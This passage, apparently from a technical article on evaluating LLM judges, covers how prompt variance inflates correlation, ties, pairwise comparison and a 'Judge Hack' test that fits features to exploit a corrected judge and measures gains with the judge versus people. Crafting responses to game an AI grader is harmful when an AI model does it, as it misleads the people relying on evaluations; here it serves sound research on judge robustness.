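The overall correlation was higher because some prompts lead to better responses than others. Suppose a judge gives two responses to an easy prompt 90 points each and two responses to a hard prompt 40 each, while the reference scores are 0.9 and 0.8 for the first pair and 0.4 and 0.3 for the second. The overall correlation is 0.98, but the judge doesn't identify the better response in either pair. In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time.

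Direct comparison recovered much of the missing information. On 7,000 pairs, it reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. Both recovery figures were inflated by 500 easy pairs that included a deliberately unhelpful response. The gain was less consistent when the judge had to find the best of four responses with a limited number of comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues also found that superficial features influence pairwise comparison more than pointwise scoring.

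A check should test the correction on the kind of decision the judge will make. AlpacaEval's length correction brought its ranking of models closer to the human ranking. That is good evidence for using the correction on a leaderboard but weak evidence for using it to select responses. For selection, the check should measure recovery, the share of ties and, separately, human agreement on close pairs.

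### Trying to exploit the corrected judge

None of these checks use responses written to exploit the corrected judge, so a correction can pass them and still leave or create a feature that a writer could exploit. Judge Hack can test for this, although Calderon and colleagues ran it only on uncorrected judges.

The researcher first fits a new regression to the corrected judge's choices. Reusing the original judge's top features would make the test too easy, because the correction targeted them. A judge corrected towards Reddit votes, for example, might now give confidence and authority its largest weights. The rest of the experiment follows Judge Hack, including the control with random features, but people also judge the same pairs.

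The main result is how much more the top features help with the judge than with people. Suppose that before the correction, top features gain 21 points over random ones with the judge and 8 with people, an excess of 13. After the correction, with the new features, the gains are 12 and 9, an excess of 3. With 400 comparisons of each kind and independent errors, each excess has a standard error of about 5 points, so the first is clearly above zero and the second is not. But the 10-point fall in the excess has a standard error of about 7 points, so it isn't enough to show that the correction helped. About 1,600 comparisons of each kind would halve that error.

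An expert or a program should also check the facts in the winning responses. If people and the corrected judge both prefer confident answers that are wrong, the excess will be close to zero. A rise in factual errors among the judge's chosen responses would reveal this shared bias.
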